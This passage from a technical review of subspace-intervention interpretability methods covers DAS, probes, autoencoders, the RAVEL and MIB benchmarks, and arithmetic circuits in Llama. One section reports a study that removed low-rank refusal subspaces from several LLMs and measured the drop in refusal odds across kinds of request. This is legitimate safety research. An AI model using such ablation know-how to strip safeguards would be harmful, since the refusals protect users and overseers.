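A large subspace can also score perfectly without holding the variable in the form the hypothesis states. In BERT, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for "the first word implies the second" and found a smaller subspace that behaved as the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the model had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. In the 16-neuron network, the same test on the subspace for "this pair is equal" gave chance-level results, which suggests that this network represented equality itself.

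The usual way to set the rank is to train a separate rotation for each of several sizes and keep the best, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* does. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would take 1,024 training runs at every site. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Instead of swapping a fixed number of coordinates, it mixes base and source:

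h_new = Rᵀ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_b + m ∘ R h_s].

Here m is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each rotated coordinate, and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A coordinate with m = 1 comes from the source, and one with m = 0 stays at its base value. The numbers are close to 1 between two boundaries and close to 0 outside them:

m_i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β).

Gradient descent can move the boundaries b₁ and b₂ because m changes smoothly with them. The temperature β controls how sharply m changes at the boundaries, and training gradually lowers it. Suppose the upper boundary b₂ is at 10. With β = 2, the second factor is 0.73 for coordinate 8 and 0.27 for coordinate 12, so the patch partially swaps both coordinates. With β = 0.1, the factors are practically 1 and 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every m_i to 0 or 1.

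They applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 dimensions, so R has 16.8 million entries. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and the model had to answer yes if the amount was within the range. Two hypotheses about how the model did this used yes-or-no variables, such as whether the amount exceeds the lower limit. Their maximum IIAs were 0.90 and 0.86, about the same as the model's task accuracy of 0.85. The maximum was 0.70 for a hypothesis based on the midpoint of the range and 0.72 for one that treated the range as a single unit.

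In the successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. A yes-or-no variable needs only one dimension in principle, so the learned size is better understood as sufficient than as the smallest possible.

Because a trained rotation has so many adjustable numbers, a good score has to be checked against controls. When Wu and colleagues replaced the trained rotation with a random one, IIA at one of the best sites dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. They also trained a rotation on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where the maximum IIA was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the training range. When they searched a LLaMA model with random weights, some rotations reached 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most frequent label. All of these rotations failed completely under the prompt changes that the Alpaca rotations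 had survived. Held-out pairs from the same template are a weaker test than new ranges, new wording or new answer words.

### Other ways to choose the directions

To use DAS, a researcher has to write a complete algorithm and use it to label pairs of inputs. Other methods have lighter or different requirements.

| Method | Needed to find the directions | Needed to match them to a variable |
|---|---|---|
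| Difference of means | Inputs labelled with one of two values | Nothing more |
| Linear probe | Inputs labelled with the variable's value | Nothing more |
| Principal components | Unlabelled activations | A selection step, usually with counterfactual labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations | The same selection step |
| Learned mask | An existing set of features, such as neurons | Counterfactual labels |
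| Nearly independent subspaces | Unlabelled activations | Interpretation afterwards |
| DAS | Counterfactual labels from an algorithm | Nothing more |
| Behavioural program | A list of possible answers and an exchange rule | Nothing more |

The simplest choice of direction, which needs no training, is the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs, such as positive and negative reviews. But this direction includes everything that differs between the groups on average, so if the positive reviews are also longer, it will partly represent length.

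A linear probe uses a weight matrix W to predict the variable from the activation. Geiger and colleagues point out that the rows of W span a subspace, which a researcher can patch like any other. However, later layers may not use the directions in that subspace.

### Removing a subspace that a probe can read

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Two other quantities describe the structure of the sequence: the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. In the basic model, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67,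 and its estimates of distance at 0.35.

The researchers then removed each probe's subspace from the activation:

h_new = h − P Pᵀ h.

This is the patch formula with a vector of zeros as the source. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random subspace of the same size. For distance, in a model with 64-dimensional activations, the results were:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's subspace (points) | Accuracy lost, random subspace (points) |
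|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing up to eight of the directions that the probe had found barely affected the model's performance, although removing other directions did. When 16 or more dimensions were removed, the losses varied widely, and removing that much of a 64-dimensional vector is likely to damage many things at once. Removing the depth subspace caused no loss in four models trained on harder versions of the task. By contrast, preventing the second layer's head from attending to the correct open bracket caused an average loss of 96.7 points in those models, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

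The type of the open bracket is a better example of a readable variable than distance, for which the correlation was only 0.35. A probe read the bracket type from the activation with perfect accuracy, but removing the direction the probe used still had a much smaller effect than blocking the connection.

The model may still use depth and distance despite these results. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. The weight on the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89, so the second layer's head seems to use these directions to find the bracket. Removing the same directions from the residual stream may have had so little effect because the probes read the output of the final block, after attention has finished.

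### Features found without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. These directions are orthonormal, so they can be used directly in the patch formula. But the amount of variation along a direction doesn't show how much that direction matters to the answer. Activations may vary a lot along a direction because of punctuation or sentence length, and vary little with a variable that matters to the answer.

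A sparse autoencoder learns many more features than the activation has dimensions. Its encoder turns the activation into feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder turns these back into an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values. To patch, the researcher encodes both activations, swaps the chosen feature values and decodes the result. The features need not be at right angles, so this is not a projection. As Geiger and colleagues note, the reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so the decoded activation differs from the original even when no feature values are swapped.

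With both methods, the researcher still has to find out which features belong to the variable. One way is to learn a mask, a list with a 1 for every feature to swap and a 0 for every feature to leave alone. Training starts with values in between and adjusts them until patching the selected features produces the counterfactual labels. *MIB* selects principal components, autoencoder features and neurons in this way. The features themselves are unsupervised, but choosing among them requires the same labels as DAS. The mask has far less freedom than DAS because it can only select from a fixed list and cannot rotate anything. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) also uses a mask, to select features obtained from the local geometry of the activations. On the benchmark, these features usually do better than principal components and autoencoder features.

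Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into subspaces without labels. Their starting point is that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and another word, and the subject cannot be both Alice and Bob. A model can pack such features into a few shared dimensions with little loss, because it never has to represent two of them at once. Features that often occur together would interfere if they shared dimensions, so it helps to keep them at right angles. Each group of mutually exclusive features would then have its own subspace, much like a variable that takes one value at a time.

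The method finds these subspaces using the distance between neighbouring points. Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in the x–y plane and a second group of features lies along z. When projected onto the x–y plane, every activation falls on one of three lines, so each point has a close neighbour. In the x–z plane, the two groups mix and the points spread out. The method therefore trains a rotation to minimise the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within each subspace.

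The method sets the subspace sizes in a separate step. It starts training with many small subspaces and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the activation in one helps predict the activation in another. When a pair's mutual information exceeds a threshold, the method merges the two subspaces and continues training. The researcher chooses this threshold instead of a rank.

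In an artificial model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, divided into two groups of 20, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn tested the method on circuits that earlier research had described. They changed one piece of information in the input, patched each subspace in turn, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation. This supports the idea that the model has natural subspaces. A concentrated effect doesn't show what a subspace represents, so the researchers worked that out by looking at which inputs produce similar values in it.

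### A list of answers in place of an algorithm

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) keep the training procedure of DAS but change where the labels come from. They argue that IIA only measures whether the model's output matches the algorithm's, regardless of the algorithm's internal steps, so the researcher can specify that output directly. They do this with a "semantic program", which consists of a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a patch should produce.

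In one of their examples, the base prompt is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The correct option, brown, is the second. The source prompt is another question, with labels K, B, Q and D, whose correct option is the fourth. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the list for each prompt is its four labels in order. The rule is that the base should take over the source's position, so after the patch the model should answer A, the base's fourth label. The program doesn't specify which option is correct or how the model finds it.

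The training target is the frozen model's distribution over answer positions in the source run. If the model gives C, listed second, a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05, the probabilities sum to 0.85, and dividing by this sum gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). Training adjusts the subspace until the patched base run has the same distribution. Bases and sources can be paired at random because no one has to label them.

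At one multiple-choice site in Gemma-2-2B, a subspace trained this way on 383 prompts reached an IIA of 90.8 per cent, and one trained on curated pairs with correct labels reached 91.4 per cent. The number of source prompts mattered more than careful pairing, since random pairs from only 108 prompts gave an IIA of 84.2 per cent.

Training on the model's own answers can even be an advantage, because the correct answer is a poor label for the internal state of a model that got the question wrong. The same model answered about 80 per cent of a set of school science questions correctly. In 111 of the test pairs, it had answered the source question wrongly, so patching should reproduce the wrong answer from the source run. It did so in 85.9 per cent of these pairs when the training targets were the model's own distributions, and in 72.1 per cent when they were the correct answers.

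How much work this saves depends on the variable. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 and 65, and to write it a researcher has to work out the sum with and without the carry, which is most of what the full algorithm does. The model's distribution must also be informative. DAS did better in a task about the attributes of cities, where the distribution was spread thinly over many answers. Muratore and Mathis add that more than one subspace may satisfy the same program. This is equally true of DAS, because its loss also depends only on the outputs. Writing out the full algorithm does not by itself make the subspace unique.

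## Separating variables held in the same activation

An intervention isolates a variable if it changes that variable and leaves the others alone. Training a subspace to produce the right counterfactual answer doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a researcher trains a subspace for a city's continent, using only prompts that ask about continents. Patching it from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". But a subspace that copied everything about Tokyo would also produce "Asia". To check whether the subspace changes only the continent, the researcher has to ask the patched model about something else, such as the language people in Paris speak.

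### Testing for isolation with facts about cities

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark mostly uses facts that the model gets right without a patch, so that the model's own errors don't count against a method.

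With continent as the target variable and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source, the test works like this:

| Base prompt | No patch | Patch that isolates continent | Patch that copies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |

The Cause score is the share of patches after which the target attribute has the source's value. The Iso score is the share after which another attribute keeps its base value, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the mean of the two:

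Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

If the two cities differ in every attribute, a patch that copies everything has a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of 0, and a patch that does nothing has the reverse. Both get a final score of 50 per cent, so that is the baseline for judging a method.

In these experiments, ordinary DAS trains only on prompts that ask about the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which penalises changes to the other attributes:

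L = L_Cause + (average of L_Iso over the other attributes).

They call this multi-task DAS. They tested it and several other methods on Llama2-7B, patching the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives each method's score, in per cent, at its best layer.

| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
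| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Scores below 50 are possible because a patched model can give an answer that is right for neither city. The best method scores only 10 to 16 points above 50. Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores but lower Iso scores. Multi-task DAS used about 4 per cent of the dimensions.

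Some attributes separated much better than others. Patching the subspace that ordinary DAS had found for continent also changed the time zone in 62 per cent of cases. Multi-task training removed most side effects of this kind and separated language from continent, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is how the model stores these facts rather than a particular training objective, at least at this one position in this one model. Depth also affected separation, with the Iso score for the country subspace rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

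### Results on other tasks

*MIB* extends the comparison to more tasks and to newer models. One of its two tracks is about finding circuits, the components and connections that a model uses for a task. The other is about finding causal variables, and it has five tasks:

- synthetic multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, from a dataset called ARC
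- the country, continent and language of RAVEL's cities
- indirect object identification (IOI)
- two-digit addition, with the carry as the variable.

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and, for IOI, GPT-2 small. At each layer, the researchers try a few hand-picked token positions and keep the one with the highest score. They report the average score over all layers and the score at the best layer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that later used the benchmark.

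For multiple choice, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. In one example, the base question asks for the colour of salmon meat and lists A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink), so the answer is D. The source question is the same but lists E (gray), Z (black), F (pink) and L (white), so the answer is F. Patching only the position from the source into the base should make the model answer C, the base's third letter, whereas patching the letter should make it answer F.

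These are the IIA scores for Gemma-2, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice columns cover the questions about colours. The last row comes from Muratore and Mathis, who later ran the same tests with random subspaces the same size as the DAS subspaces.

| Method | Continent | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) |
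| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) |
| Mask on principal components | 63 (70) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) |
| Whole state | 48 (62) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) |
| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 33 (33) | 19 (28) |

DAS has the highest average in all three columns. Its lead over replacing the whole state was similar in Llama-3.1, with 75 against 53 for continent and 77 against 46 for position. This lead is not surprising, since DAS is the only method here that uses the counterfactual labels to construct its directions. *MIB* treats DAS's scores as a target for methods that find features without labels.

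The mask on plain neurons did well for such a simple method, coming second in all three columns and beating DAS on the letter at its best layer. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons on any of these variables when averaged over layers, although their main purpose is to provide more meaningful units than neurons. The researchers used published general-purpose autoencoders and had only about 100 training examples for the colour questions, but the features did no better on the science questions, which had thousands. The result doesn't rule out unsupervised features in general, because the local-geometry features from *From Directions to Regions* beat autoencoder features by up to 15 points on the colour questions and nearly matched the neuron mask in Gemma-2.

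### What the scores have to be compared with

Whole-state patching reaches 100 per cent for the answer letter because one of the sites is the readout (the last layer at the last token). Patching there always produces the source's answer, which is also what the hypothesis predicts for this variable, so the score would be 100 per cent however the model had found the letter. The averages across sites are more informative. Whole-state patching averages 61 per cent, because at other sites the letter is mixed with information about position, while DAS averages 95. But the DAS subspace for the letter has half as many dimensions as the activation, so DAS has not located the letter narrowly.

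Replacing the whole state scores 48 per cent on continent for a different reason. *MIB* balances this test so that half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute and half ask about another one. Replacing the whole state copies everything about the source city, which gives the predicted answer in the first half and usually a wrong one in the second. Leaving the state unchanged fails in most of the first half and succeeds in the second.

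Muratore and Mathis's random subspaces show how a patch with almost no effect scores in practice. In Gemma-2, they averaged 50 per cent for country, 55 for language and 61 for continent. The scores probably differ because two cities sometimes share the target attribute, in which case no change is needed, and two random cities are much more likely to share a continent than a country. If a fraction p of the pairs share the attribute, doing nothing scores 50 + 50p per cent, so a score of 61 corresponds to p = 0.22. On continent, DAS scores 14 points higher than a random subspace and 27 points higher than the whole state. The random subspace is the more reasonable baseline, because the whole state scores 13 points lower than it does.

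In *MIB*, a patch that does nothing scores 33 per cent on the position of the answer. The score is an average over three kinds of base and source pair, which differ in the position of the correct option, in the option letters, or in both. When only the letters differ, base and source have the same position, so leaving the output unchanged is correct.

Muratore and Mathis also tested isolation more directly by changing the option labels after training. They trained position subspaces at layer 17 of Gemma-2 on questions labelled with capital letters, then used digits as labels in the base question. When they copied the whole state from a question with letters, the model answered with the source's letter in 44.0 per cent of pairs, though that letter was not among the options, and with the correct digit in only 7.3 per cent. Patching only the trained subspaces produced the correct digit in 45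 to 49 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for no patch. With digits in the source and letters in the base, it produced the correct letter in 92 to 96 per cent. The subspaces therefore seem to hold the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but a model that has to answer with a digit evidently relies on something else as well.

### Choosing inputs that differ in only one variable

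The alternative to isolating a variable in the activation is to isolate it in the text. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the grammatical number of a subject. The base could be "The author near the windows" and the source "The authors near the windows". Everything except the number of the subject is the same, so the difference Δ between the two activations contains only the effects of that change. For any subspace that contains Δ,

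P Pᵀ Δ = Δ,

and patching the subspace is the same intervention as patching the whole state. If the model then switches from "is" to "are", the site carries the number of the subject or something computed from it, such as a preference for plural verbs. No training was necessary.

As with the landmark prompts, the choice of source determines what the experiment measures. In an example from *MIB*, if the source is an IOI prompt with one name replaced by a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right person to a random person, which is not quite the same as how it names the right person. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one set of pairs that swaps the correct option's symbol and another that swaps its content.

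Pairs can also separate two variables that usually change together. In IOI, a model could avoid the repeated name by remembering which name it was or by remembering whether it came first or second. *MIB* includes these prompts, here without the words in between:

| Prompt | Repeated name | Its place in the first clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Nick and John … Nick offered a nail to" | Nick | first |
| "John and Nick … Nick offered a nail to" | Nick | second |
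| "John and Nick … John offered a nail to" | John | first |

With the first prompt as base, the second changes only the place and the third changes only the name. The researchers patched the complete outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 small and fitted a formula to the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one:

0.048 + 2.005 × place + 0.768 × name,

where each variable is 1 if it matches the base and −1 if it doesn't. Changing the place lowers the predicted difference from 2.82 to −1.19, which means that the model now prefers the wrong name. Changing the name lowers it only to 1.29.

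A learned subspace added little here. When the researchers assigned the place to three of the heads and the name to the fourth, and patched whole heads, the mean squared error of the formula's predictions was 2.45 for the place and 2.82 for the name. With DAS subspaces inside the heads, the errors were 2.20 and 2.08. Muratore and Mathis got 2.27 and 2.93 when they ran DAS themselves, so the improvement for the name may not be real.

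Choosing the inputs doesn't work when one variable depends on another. In the question about salmon, moving "pink" from the fourth option to the third changes the position of the answer, but it also changes the letter from D to C. Patching the position and patching the letter should then both produce C, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Changing only the letters isolates the letter, because the position stays the same. But no pair with the same list of letters can isolate the position, since a different position always means a different letter. To distinguish position from letter, the researcher has to change both the position and the list of letters, as in the pair whose predicted answers are C and F. The same difficulty arises for other intermediate results, including the carry. In *MIB*'s pairs that differ in the carry, the tens digit of the answer also changes.

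Whole-state patching also fails when no real example has the needed combination of values. A researcher can find two cities in the same country where people speak different languages, such as Zurich and Geneva, or two cities with the same language in different countries, such as Berlin and Vienna. But a country determines its continent, apart from a few countries that span two. Hardly any two cities share a country but differ in continent, so whole-state patching generally cannot change the continent alone. A subspace patch could, if the model represented country and continent in different directions. The patched activation might then represent Paris as being in both France and Asia. No real city has that combination, so the model's response may reveal little about how it handles real cities.

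Whole-state patching can isolate number only when the source and base sentences match in other respects. If the source is "The dogs in the park" and the base is "The author near the windows", patching at the noun transfers the noun's meaning as well as its number. A subspace for number can be tested on such unrelated sentences, and success is evidence that the model represents grammatical number in the same way for both nouns.

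### Subspaces that overlap

A subspace can isolate a variable only if it doesn't overlap much with the directions of the others. Let P_A and P_B be matrices with orthonormal columns for two subspaces. Patching the first adds P_A P_Aᵀ Δ to the activation, which changes the coordinates in the second by

P_Bᵀ P_A P_Aᵀ Δ.

This is zero for every Δ only if the subspaces are at right angles, that is, if P_Bᵀ P_A = 0. For two subspaces of k dimensions each, a common measure of overlap is

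(1/k) × (sum of the squared entries of P_Bᵀ P_A).

The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. It is 0.5 for two planes that share one direction and whose other directions are at right angles.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied how interventions on one behaviour affect others in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment covered refusals of five kinds of request, including requests for copyrighted material and for help with deception. For each kind, they compared activations on prompts that told the model to comply with those on prompts that told it to refuse, and took the two main directions of difference. They then removed one of these two-dimensional subspaces and measured the change in the log odds of refusing.

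In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for one kind of request changed the log odds by an average of 5.03 for that kind and 4.73 for the other kinds. The corresponding averages were 4.06 and 3.71 in Llama-3-8B, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral-7B. Removing random subspaces changed the log odds by at most 0.025. The side effects were often one-sided. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspaces for those had much less effect on refusals of deceptive requests.

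These results are less surprising given that all five behaviours involve the same choice between refusing and complying. The researchers identified directions related to this choice and excluded them when measuring overlap, but left them in the subspaces they removed from the model. Much of the effect on other kinds of request may therefore come from removing a shared decision to refuse. This may also explain why overlap was a poor guide to the size of the side effects. Some pairs with high overlap hardly affected each other, while some with low overlap affected each other strongly. Unlike multi-task DAS, their method also didn't train the subspaces to avoid side effects. The experiment is a good reason to measure effects on other behaviours before calling an intervention targeted, but it doesn't show that the behaviours are inseparable.

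### Variables that a site holds only for some inputs

An average score can hide that a hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for groups of inputs within which patching works. They link two inputs if patching in both directions gives the predicted answers, then search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked. To check that a group isn't an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to recognise its members among new inputs.

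Their first example is a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. DAS found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. The search divided the inputs into two groups, one in which "A and B" was always false and one in which it was always true. When "A and B" is false, the final answer is the same as C, so a site that holds only C can look as if it holds the answer.

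A short calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the site holds only C, and that the researcher pairs inputs at random.

1. The source's C is true half of the time. The patched model then answers "true", as the hypothesis predicts.
2. When the source's C is false, the prediction is right only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. This has a probability of (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625.
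3. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81.

A site that never holds the final answer can therefore score about as high as the one DAS found. Li and colleagues did locate C at that site in a separate search.

Their second example uses whole-state patching. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct received ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were linked. Most inputs in the good group asked about the first three statements or the last one, and most of the remaining inputs asked about the six in between. Selecting only inputs that asked about the first three or the last raised the IIA to 90 per cent, and selecting inputs with a classifier based on autoencoder features raised it to 98 per cent. The hypothesis thus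 describes the model's behaviour well near the ends of the list, but the model must do something else in the middle.

The method gave a worse result for RAVEL. Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, and the subspace had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent on new data. They found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But when both cities have the same language, patching the language should change nothing, so a patch with no effect would score well. The high scores show only that the patch does little damage. It mostly failed between cities with different languages, where it should have changed the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the training protected the other attributes by collapsing the representation of language.

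## What subspace interventions added to token-level maps in arithmetic and other tasks

Training a rotation at every layer and position would take a lot of compute, so researchers often start with a sweep of whole-state patches and run DAS only at the sites that look important. Feucht and colleagues did this to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Their experiments suggest that the model adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, as they do the days of the week, but Llama doesn't seem to find the answer by moving six steps around it.

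The model correctly answered every question whose sum was at most 12, but only 68 per cent of those with sums from 13 to 24. These mistakes are already evidence against the circle, on which four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January.

### The whole-state maps

The researchers first copied whole residual stream vectors between 4,096 pairs of prompts per task. For weekdays, the base could be "three days after Friday" and the source "two days after Monday". The answer then shows what the patch has moved:

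| Information moved | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Monday |
| Offset ("two") | Sunday |
| Starting day ("Monday") | Thursday |
| Both | Wednesday |

At the last position in layer 15, 81 per cent of the patches produced the answer that fits a change of offset. From about layer 18, patches there produced the source's answer. The researchers could cleanly replace the starting day only at the token that names it, and this stopped working after layers 15 to 17.

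This is probably because attention brings the offset to the last position slightly before the starting day. In between, copying the whole state moves only the offset. Once the starting day arrives, the state contains both, so a whole-state patch at the last position cannot move the day alone.

The map also can't show when the model does the addition. Copying the last state produces the source's answer as soon as that state contains both the day and the offset, even if the model hasn't added them yet.

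### Separating the starting point from the offset

Feucht and colleagues then trained DAS at the last position, after every attention block and every MLP. They did this separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition ("a+b="), using only prompts that the model answered correctly. These are the best scores at layer 18 on 512 held-out pairs, in per cent, with the rank in brackets:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
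|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 (8) | 97.5 (8) | 85.2 (8) |
| Weekdays | 98.7 (8) | 98.5 (8) | 98.3 (8) |
| Hours | 94.0 (16) | 95.6 (14) | 94.3 (16) |
| Addition | 61.7 (16) | 63.8 (15) | 96.6 (16) |

For addition, the starting point is the first number and the offset is the second. In the three calendar tasks, DAS could replace either input without changing the other. The paper gives the accuracy as over 95 per cent, although two of the six scores are slightly lower. Whole-state patching at the same position could not replace only the starting day. Just after the MLP, the score for the starting month was about 80 points lower, which suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs.

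The fall in the input scores is better evidence for this than the rise in the answer score, because a subspace that just contained both inputs would also produce the source's answer.

Plain addition only partly fits the pattern. The sum was easy to replace after the MLP, but neither number was easy to replace before it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two numbers in a more fused form. It has little need to track which came first, since order doesn't affect the sum. The four tasks still have similar profiles across the layers, but a single layer could perform different computations for different tasks. To test whether the model adds numbers when it answers calendar questions, the researchers moved information between tasks.

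### Moving a sum from one task to another

One experiment used an addition prompt such as "6+8=" as the source and any question about months as the base. The researchers combined the answer subspaces they had trained for the two tasks and patched within their joint span, with no further training. If both tasks use the same kind of sum, the model should answer February, whatever the base question asks.

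At layer 18, the model converted the sum to the predicted month, day or hour at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, it was about as accurate as on ordinary questions with sums in the same range. It answered with a month rather than "14", so the patch had changed the sum but not the kind of answer the prompt called for, whereas copying the whole state could easily have changed both.

The reverse experiment is more informative because it reveals the number that the model computed before converting it to a month. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14 (8 + 6). Over 60 per cent of these patches produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114. Calendar sums are always small, so the model may never specify the hundreds digit when it computes them.

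Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but patching the subspace gave a different number for each, so the subspace doesn't just encode the month's name in a form the model can use on addition prompts. The patch also never raised the probability of a month.

The same method can locate the source of the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching from this question into an addition problem gives 30, the correct sum. Patching gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions from questions the model had answered incorrectly. These errors probably arise when the model converts the sum to a month. A whole-state map based on the final answer would show only which positions affect the wrong month.

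These results are hard to explain as a product of DAS's training, which included no pairs that mixed two tasks and no questions that the model had answered incorrectly. If DAS had only found a way to change the answer within each task, there would be no reason to expect the patched model to give the right sum in the other.

The weekday results are less tidy. Patching into addition gave sums that were consistently 4 higher than expected if Monday is 1. When the researchers then treated Monday as 5, they predicted the results in the other direction reasonably well. For another experiment, they instead treated Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, because that gave the most consistent results. They describe this as messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. Hours are a less demanding test than months because the hour in the prompt is already a number.

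### How the model represents the sum

Earlier studies had found circular representations of ordinary numbers in language models. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reported a circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni (2025) described numbers as points on a helix and addition as a rotation, much like turning the hand of a clock.

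Each circle has a period T, and the number n sits on it at the angle 2πn/T. Numbers with the same remainder after division by T therefore share a point. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the company where many of the calendar study's researchers work, explains how the model can add on several circles in parallel:

- period 2: 6 and 8 both have remainder 0, so the sum has remainder 0
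- period 5: the remainders are 1 and 3, so the sum has remainder 4
- period 10: the remainders are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, so the sum has remainder 4.

These remainders, together with larger circles, identify 14. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to predict sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) from the activation, where n is the sum and T is the period. These sines and cosines are called Fourier features because a Fourier series also describes a quantity with waves of different periods. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. At layer 18, the same probes found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the calendar tasks. But different probes found no circle for the resulting month, weekday or hour at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the inputs had been combined.

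Since a readable feature may play no part in the answer, the researchers also used the probes to change the sum. To steer towards a sum n′, they moved the activation on each circle to the point

α r (sin θ, cos θ), with θ = 2πn′/T,

where r is the activation's original distance from the centre. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer July. Steering to 6 should give June.

On average, steering changed the answers as predicted in all four tasks, although the probes were trained only on addition. But the researchers used α = 10, which puts the activation ten times as far from the centre as before. Results for individual prompts were also noisy. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" because of the unnaturally large changes. The experiment shows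 that later layers can use these directions, but it gives less evidence about how much they rely on them at normal strength.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Beyond the Readout*. They trained DAS subspaces for arithmetic, then kept only the directions most closely aligned with Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions recovered 84 per cent of the full subspace's effect. In Gemma4-12B, the 11 most closely aligned directions recovered only 23 per cent. The circular Fourier features therefore seem to explain most of the subspace's effect in Llama, but other models may not represent sums the same way.

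### The neurons that compute it

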